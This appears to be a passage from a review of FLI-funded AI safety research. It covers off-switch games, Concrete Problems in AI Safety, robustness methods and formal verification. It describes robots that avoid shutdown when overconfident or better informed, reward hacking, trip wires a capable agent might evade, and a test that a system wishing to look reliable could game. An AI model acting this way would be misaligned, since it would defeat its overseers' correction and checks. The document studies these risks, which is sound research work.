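Hutter's group in Canberra re-examined the game in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). The group used the Harsanyi transformation, a standard device in which an imaginary player called Nature first chooses the value of the action according to known probabilities. This let the group treat a human who makes mistakes as a rational player with a randomly drawn utility function, and work out the robot's best move without assuming a bell curve. The paper made the game more general but did not overturn its main lesson. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar result with a different model, in which the human sends the robot information about her preferences. If she is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

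Ryan Carey raised a more damaging objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017; CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning). The robot has a reason to obey the off switch only if its designers gave it a suitable range of possible reward functions and sensible probabilities. Suppose a programming error makes the robot 99% sure that a harmful action is worth +1, and it believes the human errs 5% of the time. By the formula above, acting is worth 0.98 and deferring is worth 0.94, so the robot bypasses the human. People want an off switch mainly as protection against design errors, but this error makes the robot ignore it. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on much less, for example on one small module that engineers had verified.

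A confident robot is sometimes right, as the car is about the toddler, but from outside it looks much like a robot that is confident because of a bug. Smitha Milli, with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, studied this trade-off in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017). They showed that when people are imperfect, a robot that works out what they want can do better for them than one that follows orders literally. The advantage can disappear if the robot has the wrong idea of what people care about or how rational they are. Milli and her colleagues suggested that robots should decide for themselves when to obey but err on the side of obedience, which is more cautious than the original theorem might suggest.

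Learning makes Carey's problem harder. As the robot's uncertainty shrinks, so does its reason to defer, and if the human is fallible, that reason eventually disappears. This does no harm if the robot has learned the right values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still saw a use for the switch even then, because the human may know some fact about the world that the robot doesn't. They also admitted that their game makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself whether to stop.

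The original game also assumes that a rational human knows what the action is worth. Russell and several colleagues removed this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human may sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown.

For example, suppose a robot can free up space by deleting a folder. The robot knows whether there is a backup, and the owner knows whether she still needs the files, but neither can tell the other. There is a backup half the time, and she needs the files half the time, independently. Deleting the folder is worth +1, unless she needs the files and there is no backup, when it is worth −3. If the robot always asks, an owner who needs the files will refuse, because given what she knows, deletion is worth (1 − 3)/2 = −1 on average. The expected value of always asking is 0.5. If the robot deletes the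 folder without asking when there is a backup, and asks only when there isn't, the expected value rises to 0.75.

The robot could tell her about the backup if they could talk, and better communication never lowers the best value the two can achieve together. But Russell and his colleagues found that a limited amount of communication can make the robot defer less often. This weakens the hope that a robot whose goal is to help will also leave its off switch alone, since an advanced AI would probably have a lot of information that its users lack.

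### Influence on training methods

By 2018 the Berkeley work had entered the mainstream literature. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, covers cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and two related methods. In inverse reward design, also from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about the true one, which in experiments reduced the harm from badly written rewards. In learning from human preferences, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the agent trains on that function.

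Developers of language models later adopted the third method widely. It shares Russell's premise that a machine should get its objective from people's judgements because nobody can write the objective down. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, had held an FLI grant for a different but related idea. The Berkeley game probably shouldn't be credited with the method, though, since researchers had several reasons to want a substitute for handwritten rewards.

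The usual form of preference training also leaves out the most distinctive part of Russell's proposal, the machine's uncertainty about what people want. It produces one estimate of the reward, which the training algorithm then maximises as if it were correct. The model has no explicit range of possible human objectives, and nothing in the method makes it treat a shutdown command as evidence about what people want. A chatbot may ask what its user meant before it starts work, as Russell wanted the robot in Midas's palace to do. But it could have learned to do so because people preferred such answers during training, and in that case the off-switch theorems would not apply to it.

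## What did machine-learning researchers do with their safety grants?

Russell's group at Berkeley worked on a problem that would matter most with very capable machines. Most machine-learning researchers with FLI grants started from faults in 2015 systems. FLI funded their work, betting that making existing systems reliable would also help with AGI.

Jacob Steinhardt argued for much the same approach in his 2015 essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He thought that AI should get at least as much safety engineering as a bridge, and that highly capable AI would probably need extra precautions.

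In his view, machine learning did not yet meet even the ordinary standard. Engineers could not easily see why a model with hundreds of thousands of parameters made a particular prediction, change one part of it without affecting the rest, or tell when it would work in a new setting. He cited a program that classified names in text with 92% accuracy on one dataset but 58% on another that looked similar. He expected few machine-learning researchers to deny these faults, but thought the field was doing very little to fix them compared with its work on making systems more capable.

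Extra precautions might be necessary partly because machines learn facts more easily than values. A machine with false beliefs will make wrong predictions, which it can detect, but it may never get evidence that its values are wrong. People cannot simply supply the right values, because they are often mistaken about what they value and do not always act on it.

A machine would therefore have to infer values from indirect and unreliable evidence. Machine-learning researchers already routinely studied learning from such evidence, which they called *weakly supervised learning*. Steinhardt wanted better theory for it, especially proofs that a program will recover a hidden quantity under well-understood assumptions. Such theory could help programs classify images without labels now, and might later help machines learn values.

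### Five problems with a cleaning robot

Steinhardt was also one of the six researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of safety problems for machine learning published in June 2016. Two of the six gave a university as their affiliation, Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. The paper concentrates on accidents, meaning unintended harm from a badly designed system, and illustrates each problem with a robot that cleans an office.

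| Problem | What the robot might do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase to finish sooner | Its objective ignores the vase |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess | Its objective has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone | People cannot check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | It learns by trying things |
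| Distributional shift | Use office methods on a factory floor | Its training did not cover factories |

Side effects are harder to prevent than they look. A designer could penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. Penalising every difference between the office's present state and its starting state would make the robot try to stop other people from changing the office. The designer could instead penalise differences from how the office would have been if the robot had done nothing. But suddenly doing nothing can be dangerous, for example if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

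Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for being in a position to cause harm. One existing measure of an agent's influence, *empowerment*, is the most information that the agent's possible actions can carry about its future state. Empowerment measures how precisely the agent controls things, so it can miss a very large effect. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone.

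They suggested simple experiments for each of the problems they discussed. In one, an agent would move a block through a different arrangement of vases each time, without being told to avoid breaking them. In another, it would learn to play Atari games while being told its reward only a few times, and would otherwise rely on the on-screen score. They also wanted more realistic versions of Ring and Orseau's delusion box, since earlier work on reward hacking had been mostly theoretical.

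A researcher could run these experiments without taking any position on AGI, which was useful in 2016. Conn (2016) recalls in *Transcript* that researchers at that summer's White House symposia on AI often insisted talks cover only short-term issues. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the list, Olah described most earlier discussion of AI safety as "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei and colleagues thought extreme scenarios about superintelligence were unnecessary and could make the discussion less precise.

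"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" probably helped researchers publish on some of its problems more than on others. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, while side effects and reward hacking had much less. Most of the machine-learning researchers with FLI grants worked on some form of distributional shift, which they could already publish in the usual places.

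### Estimating errors without the right answers

Percy Liang's project at Stanford began with the observation that a self-driving system might do well in most conditions but fail badly in a natural disaster. Most systems could not detect when they were outside the conditions they were built for. According to the project summary on the Future of Life Institute's website, Liang wanted to train models that work across a range of conditions, learn the process that produced the data, and detect failures in time to fall back on something safer.

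Engineers normally measure a model's error by comparing its answers with the correct ones, but new data often come without correct answers. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) showed how to estimate the error without them, from how well different parts of the model agree.

The basic idea dates from 1979. Suppose three programs each look at a different part of a photograph and decide whether it shows a cat or a dog. Assume that each is equally accurate on cats and dogs, and that their mistakes are independent. If programs i and j are right with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

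aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ).

With cᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, this simplifies to 2aᵢⱼ − 1 = cᵢcⱼ.

Suppose the first and second programs agree on 74% of the photographs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32 and c₂c₃ = 0.24, so c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. This gives c₁ = 0.8, which means the first program is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. None of this requires anyone to identify the animals in the photographs. Two programs would not be enough, because one rate of agreement cannot determine two unknown accuracies.

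The figures also fit a second solution, c₁ = −0.8, in which the programs are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Unlabelled photographs cannot rule this out. If everyone swapped the meanings of "cat" and "dog", the photographs would look the same but most answers would be wrong. Steinhardt and Liang therefore calculate the lowest error under any matching of classes to labels. This equals the true error as long as the model's answers match the correct labels better than they match any rearrangement of them.

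Earlier researchers had mostly counted answers as right or wrong. Steinhardt and Liang extended the method to models that give each class a score, and to measures of error, or *loss*, that penalise a confident mistake more than a hesitant one.

1. Divide each input x into three parts, or *views*, that are independent of one another once the true class y is fixed. The loss must have the form A(x) − f₁(x₁, y) − f₂(x₂, y) − f₃(x₃, y), where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the scores from the three views. The term A(x) does not depend on the label.
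2. Define the unknowns. The matrix M_v contains the average score that view v gives to class i when the true class is j, and πⱼ is the share of inputs in class j.
3. Use the unlabelled data to calculate the average scores, and the average products of scores from two and three different views. Independence ties these averages to the unknowns. For example, if h₁ and h₂ are the lists of scores from the first two views, E[h₁h₂ᵀ] = M₁ diag(π) M₂ᵀ.
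4. Solve the equations by *tensor decomposition*, which breaks a three-dimensional table of numbers into simpler parts.
5. Match the classes to the labels in the way that gives the lowest loss, then calculate the expected loss, R = E[A(x)] − Σⱼ πⱼ Σ_v (M_v)ⱼⱼ.

The number of examples the method needs grows with the square of the precision required, so halving the error in the estimate takes four times as many. In practice, it also grows with roughly the cube of the number of classes. It does not depend on image size or the number of model parameters. The method fails if the views contain no information about the class.

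The method's main attraction is that it can work when the new data is very different from the training data. Existing methods generally worked only if the two were similar or the relationship between inputs and labels stayed the same.

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They built each image from three random examples of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, which guaranteed three independent views. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images and tested it on 10,000 others, changing pixel brightness by increasing amounts. The method estimated the model's error accurately throughout.

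They also used the unlabelled images to retrain the model. The retrained model did worse than the original when the images had changed only slightly, but much better when they had changed a lot. With large changes, its performance stayed close to that of a model trained on the same kind of images as the test. Retraining also generally worked when the original model had learned from only 300 labelled images, though the results varied more.

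These experiments are good evidence for the mathematics, but Steinhardt and Liang designed the data to satisfy their main assumption, that an input can be split into three independent views. It is much less clear that a camera image of a street can be split this way. They acknowledged that this assumption was the most restrictive part of their method and asked whether the method could work with views that were partly dependent.

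The main text of their paper does not discuss AGI. They wanted machine-learning systems to come with a *contract*, as ordinary software does, that guarantees a certain result if a stated condition holds. The paper fits Steinhardt's call for theory about recovering hidden quantities, but the hidden quantity here is a classifier's error, which is very different from human values.

### Programs that can answer "I don't know"

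Thomas Dietterich's project at Oregon State was about what he called unknown unknowns. A chess program has all the rules of its game, and a program that uses probabilities can handle the uncertainties its designers thought of. Dietterich was concerned with everything the designers had left out. In the summary published by the Future of Life Institute, he proposed systems that would detect unexpected changes, act cautiously and ask people for help.

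One of his planned methods builds on *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The program measures how odd a new example would look with each possible label. It drops any label that would make the example odder than 95% of past examples were with their correct labels, so the remaining set includes the right answer about 95% of the time.

This guarantee depends on new examples coming from the same source as the old ones, which an unknown unknown can change. Dietterich's team therefore planned to base the scores on *anomaly detection*, which looks for data unlike anything seen before. An unfamiliar kind of object should look odd under every label, and the program would then ask for help.

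Dietterich wanted planning systems to put safety before utility. Given a safe plan with an expected utility of 6 and a plan with an expected utility of 10 that might have an unsafe outcome, his system would pick the safe one, while an ordinary utility maximiser would pick the other. He also wanted systems to track as many variables as possible, because a system cannot detect a side effect on something it does not represent.

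One of the project's papers was a theoretical study of how many examples a detector of rare patterns needs. Dietterich was also president of the AAAI, and he gave his presidential address, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, in Phoenix in February 2016. He gave the same talk in Shenzhen and Nanjing in May.

Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago studied programs that are too confident in unfamiliar situations. He focused on *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. For example, a program trained to spot pedestrians in daylight might have to work at night. The usual remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs, but this does not help much if hardly any examples are similar.

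Ziebart proposed planning for the worst case that is still consistent with past data. The program plays a game against an imaginary opponent who chooses the answers. Those answers must fit the training data, so the opponent has little freedom where relevant data are plentiful and can choose anything where there are none.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the program gave to the correct one. If the program gives 90% to one answer, the opponent can make the other one correct, for a penalty of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If the program gives each answer 50%, the penalty is about 0.7 whatever the opponent does. So when the program has no information about which answer is correct, its best choice is to give both the same probability.

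The first year's papers applied this approach to predicting quantities under covariate shift and to choosing among several classes. The approach may be too cautious to be useful, for example if it makes a car unsure about every unfamiliar road. It also assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same. Steinhardt and Liang did not assume this, but they needed three independent views of the data, so both methods rely on an assumption about unlabelled data.

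Fuxin Li wanted to predict when a deep image-recognition network would be wrong. Researchers had recently found that changes too small for people to see could sharply increase a network's errors. Li planned to identify the region of the space of possible images that a network had learned to handle, and to treat its answers as less reliable the further an image was from that region. A robot could then avoid dangerous manoeuvres when its vision was unreliable. But an image with a tiny change remains close to the original, so distance alone might miss some of the errors such changes cause. None of the publications FLI selected from the first round concerns this kind of network.

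### Certificates, attacks and traps

Three other researchers studied different ways a system can fail. Stefano Ermon worked on programs that estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a pedestrian will cross the road. Exact methods are too slow for large problems, and fast approximate ones usually don't guarantee accuracy. Ermon wanted fast methods with a guaranteed limit on their error.

Benjamin Rubinstein studied attacks that disguise an input to fool a trained model or corrupt the data a model learns from. He treated both as optimisation problems in which the attacker looks for the most damaging change. He aimed to build software that engineers could use to test their own systems for such weaknesses.

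Adrian Weller's plan for AI agents that police other agents included setting traps for those that misbehave. Amodei and colleagues suggested similar traps, which they called trip wires. Engineers would leave a weakness that a well-behaved agent would not exploit, then stop any agent that did. They warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it while continuing to do less obvious harm.

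### Would they have done this work anyway?

One objection to these grants is that the researchers would have studied much the same problems without them. Open Philanthropy worried that researchers across the programme might relabel their existing work as safety research, and the machine-learning projects are an obvious place to look for this. The summaries published by the Future of Life Institute contain little about AGI.

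| Researcher | Aim | Advanced AI in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Liang | Models that work in new conditions and detect their own failures | Not mentioned |
| Dietterich | Safe action despite unknown unknowns | Only "future AI systems" in general |
| Ziebart | Cautious prediction when data change | Human-level intelligence, as a comparison |
| Li | Confidence estimates for deep networks | Not mentioned |
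| Ermon | Probability estimates with guarantees | Not mentioned |
| Rubinstein | Tools for finding weaknesses to attack | Not mentioned |
| Weller | Agents that police other agents | Potentially superintelligent machines |

Steinhardt and Liang traced work on changing data back to at least 2000, and a researcher could continue it without mentioning safety. But this does not show that these particular researchers would have written these papers anyway. Steinhardt thought reliability received far too little attention compared with capability, which could be true even if the literature on it was large.

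Defenders of the grants can also point to the people the grants brought together. Steinhardt, Liang, Dietterich and Weller organised a workshop on reliable machine learning with Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, held at the ICML conference on 23 June 2016. The participants discussed attacks on training data, agents that take risk into account, and ways to guarantee that a learned policy obeys a logical rule. An organiser reported that "a research community is coalescing nicely around these questions".

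An organiser is not a neutral judge, but there was other contact of this kind. Dietterich and his colleague Alan Fern had joined a MIRI workshop on transparency that May, with researchers from FHI, Google and Hutter's group. Few of the technical papers would have given them a reason to meet. The grants therefore seem to have connected mainstream researchers with people who worried about AGI more than they changed what those researchers studied.

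### Would reliability carry over to AGI?

Even entirely new research on reliability would help with AGI only if it still worked on much more capable systems. In a MIRI research agenda, Taylor (2016) rejected long-term solutions that depend on a system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of some strategy. Weller's traps would fail this test if agents learned to recognise them.

Steinhardt and Liang's method might fail it as well. It treats agreement between the views as a sign of accuracy, so a system that knew about the test and wanted to look reliable could make them agree. If the three programs in the cat and dog example always gave the same answer, the formula would rate each as perfect. The problem does not arise in their experiments because an ordinary image classifier does not try to look reliable.

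A different criticism concerns the comparison with bridges. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, by a former employee of an engineering firm, points out that engineers usually know exactly what a component should do, such as produce a measurement at fixed intervals with limited noise. Nobody could write such a specification for an AGI that founds and runs a company. Steinhardt had noticed the same difference in 2015. Robustness research can help a system keep doing what it was trained to do in a new setting, but someone still has to decide whether it was trained to do the right thing.

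The bet's value also depends on when AGI arrives and how it works. Owen Cotton-Barratt had a grant from the Future of Life Institute to model this choice. In a summary published by the institute, he wrote that direct work on safety is preferable if human-level AI is coming soon, while theory and building the field matter more if it is far off. He did not expect superintelligent systems to use the designs of 2015, which was a reason not to rely too heavily on fixes for those designs.

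*Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a blog post from January 2025, defends the bet on studying present systems, based on the expectation that more powerful systems will be scaled-up versions of current models. If so, researchers can develop and test safety methods on the models they have, and should doubt any method that shows no sign of working on them. The post also rejects the idea that safety will take care of itself as models improve. This argument for studying present systems is stronger now than it was in 2015, when today's most capable systems did not exist in any form.

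The problems have stayed relevant longer than any particular solution to them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which Steinhardt and John Schulman from the 2016 list co-wrote, named four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and reducing hazards when people deploy AI. Most of the grants described here were for work on the first two. Reward hacking had little literature in 2016 and was not the main subject of any of these seven projects, but it has since become a practical problem in language models such as o3.

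## What could formal-methods researchers prove about AI systems?

Formal-methods researchers try to prove that a system can never fail in a particular way, whereas the machine-learning projects mostly tried to estimate how often a system would fail or to make failure less likely. FLI funded three formal-methods projects in 2015, led by Ramana Kumar at Cambridge, Alex Aiken at Stanford and André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon. It did not fund the projects behind two influential papers of the same period, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* and *Reluplex*.

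### Specification, model and proof

A proof about a machine needs a *specification*, which states what the machine must do, and a *model*, which describes the machine and its surroundings mathematically. The proof shows that the model meets the specification.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and the specification is that it never hits the wall. In the model, its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. It measures its distance from the wall once a second. If that distance is more than 20 metres, the robot keeps going for another second. Otherwise it brakes until it stops.

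If the robot starts more than 10 metres away, it is still more than 10 metres away at every check before it brakes. It keeps going only when it has more than 20 metres left, and it then travels 10, so more than 10 metres remain at the next check. That is enough distance to brake. This proof covers every starting distance above 10 metres and a drive of any length, which testing could not do.

The proof is correct, but the robot may still crash. If a wet floor cuts its braking to 4 metres per second every second, a robot that starts braking just over 10 metres from the wall hits it at about 4.5 metres per second. The robot could also run over a cat on the way and still meet the specification, because the specification doesn't forbid it.

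### Can an agent trust its successor?

The self-improving agent in Ramana Kumar's project cannot predict everything its more capable successor will do, so it has to reason about how the successor makes decisions.

Suppose both use the same proof system T, and the successor takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The parent then wants to prove, also in T, that such actions really are safe:

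□φ → φ

Here φ is the statement that some action is safe, and □φ is the statement that T proves φ. By *Löb's theorem*, if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. A parent that could prove □φ → φ for every action could therefore prove that every action was safe, including disastrous ones.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose such a system T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means that φ is provable in T, but T does not prove φ.

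1. Add "not φ" to T as an extra assumption. The new system, T′, is consistent, because T does not prove φ.
2. T′ proves "T does not prove φ", which follows from □φ → φ and "not φ".
3. "T does not prove φ" is equivalent to "T′ is consistent". T′ therefore proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

Safety researchers call this difficulty the Löb obstacle. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, described two partial solutions. In *descending trust*, the parent uses a strong system, T₁₀₀, which can prove that whatever T₉₉ proves is true. Its successor uses T₉₉ and can trust T₉₈, and so on. Each generation uses a weaker system than the last, until no systems are left. *Model polymorphism* replaces the number with an unspecified κ. The agent proves that an action is safe for an arbitrary number of further steps, so its successors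 can keep reasoning in the same way.

Kumar had begun to implement these ideas with Benya Fallenstein of MIRI before the grant started. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used HOL4, a program that helps people write proofs in higher-order logic (HOL) and checks every step. They worked in *outer HOL* and studied *inner HOL*, a formal copy of the same logic.

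Kumar and other colleagues had already proved that anything provable in inner HOL is true under every interpretation that satisfies its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar built an interpretation in which the symbols of inner HOL mean the same as their counterparts in outer HOL. Their software goes through a formula piece by piece and proves that the two meanings match. For example, it proves that the inner expression for "the number after x" stands for the inner copy of that number. Therefore, if a suitable statement is provable in inner HOL, it is true in outer HOL.

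Because of Gödel's theorem, this required Fallenstein and Kumar to assume that a *large cardinal* exists, an infinity too large for HOL to prove that it exists. Inner HOL cannot use the same assumption again, so the trust extends down only one level. To implement model polymorphism, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the work also exposed difficulties that earlier theory had not made obvious, which was one reason to attempt an implementation.

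The FLI grant paid for them to continue. They planned an agent for Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. Its complicated *suggester*, which nobody has to trust, proposes an action and a proof that the action is no worse than a default action. A simple *verifier* checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof fails. They wanted the agent to be able to rewrite itself as a provably safe agent of the same design.

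By January 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had formalised Botworld, designed the agent and proved part of its correctness. Kumar estimated that finishing it would take another four person-years, on top of more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools. One difficulty was that the suggester's proof had to include its own copy of Botworld, and processing time grew faster than the number of definitions. In *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), Kumar said that the team had built much of the infrastructure and better understood what a prototype would take, but he did not report a finished agent.

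An agent that reasons with probabilities may avoid the Löb obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credited Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketched a proof that an agent which chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its results depend only on its outward behaviour. They found this result unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later decision it cannot predict. An agent that chooses one action at a time does have to trust such decisions, but their first theorem about it assumes that its decisions never work against each other. They called this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and went on to look for a weaker one.

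### Proofs about learning software

Aiken's project started from a more ordinary problem, that mistakes in learning software can be hard to notice. Most software with a serious mistake crashes or gives an obviously wrong answer, but a learning program may just learn a little less well, and its developers might blame the data. In its project summary, published by the Future of Life Institute, the Stanford team proposed to write learning software together with a machine-checked proof that the software does the right mathematics. They planned to start with four standard methods for updating probabilities.

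The best-known result was a different program, Certigrad, which Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill described in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017). Selsam had met Ramana Kumar at a MIRI workshop on self-reference and formal verification in April 2016.

A learning program improves a model by estimating the *gradient*, which gives the direction and rate at which the model's error changes as its parameters change. If θ stands for the parameters, L(θ) for the expected error and g for the program's random estimate, Selsam and colleagues proved that

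E[g] = ∇L(θ).

The estimates are therefore right on average. Suppose the true gradient is 3. A correct program might return 2 half the time and 4 the other half. A bug that returned 3.8 instead of 4 would lower the average to 2.9. The model would probably still learn, so testing could easily miss the bug, but the proof would fail. Selsam and colleagues also trained a network with Certigrad and found that it performed comparably to the same model in TensorFlow, Google's standard software.

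The theorem holds for exact numbers, but computers round them, and Certigrad relied on an unverified library for basic arithmetic. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce an accurate model or that L measures anything people want, so a verified program could still train an agent like the boat that circled in the lagoon.

### Proofs about machines that move

Platzer studied *cyber-physical systems*, in which a computer controls something that moves, such as a car or an aircraft. A proof about such a system has to cover both the program's decisions and the physics. Platzer's earlier prover, KeYmaera, had helped verify ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. That took considerable effort, and the grant was meant to make such proofs easier, according to Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (2016).

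In the first year, Platzer's group improved a new prover, KeYmaera X. For example, a user could now replace part of a formula with an equivalent expression without redoing the rest of the proof. The group tried the new methods on parts of the ACAS X proof and left models of AI-based systems for the second year.

A proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it. Platzer told Creighton (2018), in *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*, that a mistake anywhere in about 66,000 lines of the old prover could have made its answers wrong. In KeYmaera X, only about 2,000 lines could cause such errors. The rest of the code could use much riskier methods to search for proofs, because the small core would reject a bad one. The Botworld agent was likewise divided into a complicated part that makes proposals and a simple part that checks them.

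Platzer and his student Nathan Fulton then applied this approach to machine learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). Their agent learns by trial and error but chooses only among actions that the proof allows. A monitor checks whether the world behaves as the model predicts. In the example, the robot could learn to drive more efficiently as long as it still braked in time. If the floor was wet, the monitor would detect that the robot was slowing less than predicted, and the agent would try to return to conditions the model covers. The original guarantee no longer applies when the model is wrong, so the monitor helps but cannot make the robot safe in every situation.

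### Proofs about neural networks

Certigrad's theorem is about the software that trains a network, and Platzer's method restricts what a learning agent may do. Neither shows what a trained network has learned. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry of Berkeley discussed this and other obstacles in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They described verification as checking whether a system S, running in an environment E, satisfies a property Φ. For AI, even writing down S, E and Φ can be hard.

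| Challenge | Difficulty for a driverless car | Approach they suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list everything on a road | Learn from data, and identify the assumptions the car relies on |
| Writing the specification | Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels | Specify what the whole car does |
| Modelling a system that learns | The network is huge and may keep changing | Use simpler descriptions of the network |
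| Computing the answer | There are too many possible situations to check | Combine formal methods with well-chosen random tests |
| Designing for correctness | Finding a fault afterwards may be too late | Build in guarantees, and monitor the car as it drives |

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill and two Stanford colleagues made progress on the computing problem, with funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Intel. They studied 45 small networks designed for ACAS Xu, a drone version of the collision-avoidance system. The networks were a compact substitute for a large table of recommended manoeuvres. Each had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 artificial neurons.

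The neurons were *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. If each neuron's case is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex temporarily allows values that break the ReLU rule, repairs the violations one at a time, and considers a neuron's two cases separately only when repeated repairs to it fail.

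Katz and colleagues proved that one network would advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft was near and approaching from the left, within specified limits. The proof took about five and a half hours. Another proof took about 50 hours, some attempts ran out of time, and one search found a counterexample after about 11 hours. These results do not prove that an aircraft following the network's advice will avoid a collision. Proving that also requires a model of how the aircraft move, as in Platzer's work on ACAS X.

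Each of these networks had only about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By 2025, leading tools such as α,β-CROWN could verify some properties of image networks with millions of parameters. They usually prove that small changes to the pixels of a particular image will not change the network's answer. This is much narrower than the ACAS Xu properties, which cover a range of encounters, so progress has been smaller than the parameter counts suggest. Large language models have billions of parameters or more, and nobody has proved anything comparable about how they behave in general.

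### Who can write a specification for "safe"?

Nobody can specify what an AGI should do in every situation, and faster tools would not change that. People do not even agree on what would count as harm. Kumar and Fallenstein accepted this objection in 2017, saying that proofs about AI in general were premature because the specifications were "still unclear".

Kumar replied that a large part of the problem does not depend on the specification. He told Creighton that designers need a way to build an agent that reliably does something, whatever that is, and keeps doing it as it becomes more capable. This is a good defence of his project, since the Löb obstacle arises for any definition of safety. But successors that are proven to always keep to their specification would also keep to a bad one, much as the Canberra group's realistic agents protect a mistaken goal.

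The suggestion by Seshia and colleagues to specify the whole system goes further. Engineers can require a car to stay a certain distance from every object, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. Such a partial specification could prevent many accidents without defining everything people value. It works best when the harm is physical and easy to measure. Manipulating a user would be much harder to define.

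### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024, 17 researchers extended this approach to advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. David Dalrymple was the first author, and the others included Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Seshia and Barrett. They proposed that an AI system should come with a *world model* that describes how its actions affect the world, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a proof people can check.

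The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. If the robot's world model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wet floor on each trip, the verifier might prove that the chance of a crash on each trip is at most 1 in 1,000. This is more realistic than assuming a dry floor, but the guarantee depends on the estimate being right. Dalrymple has developed the approach as Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British research funding agency. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he discussed how to formalise more of the world and how much performance a verified AI might lose.

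Critics doubt that the world model can be good enough. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols rather than the physical world, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model precisely enough. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, supports formal verification as one of several approaches but thinks many papers substantially overclaim.

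The proposal's supporters could answer that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft. That answer is reasonable where people understand the physics and can add a safety margin, but less reassuring for a system that might look for situations its model describes badly.

Tegmark has since promoted a version that avoids much of this difficulty. In *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark 2025), the neural network writes an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets its specification, rather than acting in the world itself. Tegmark calls this *vericoding*. He reported success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, and said that success at automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Kumar's 2017 estimate of four person-years might therefore be much too high for similar work today.

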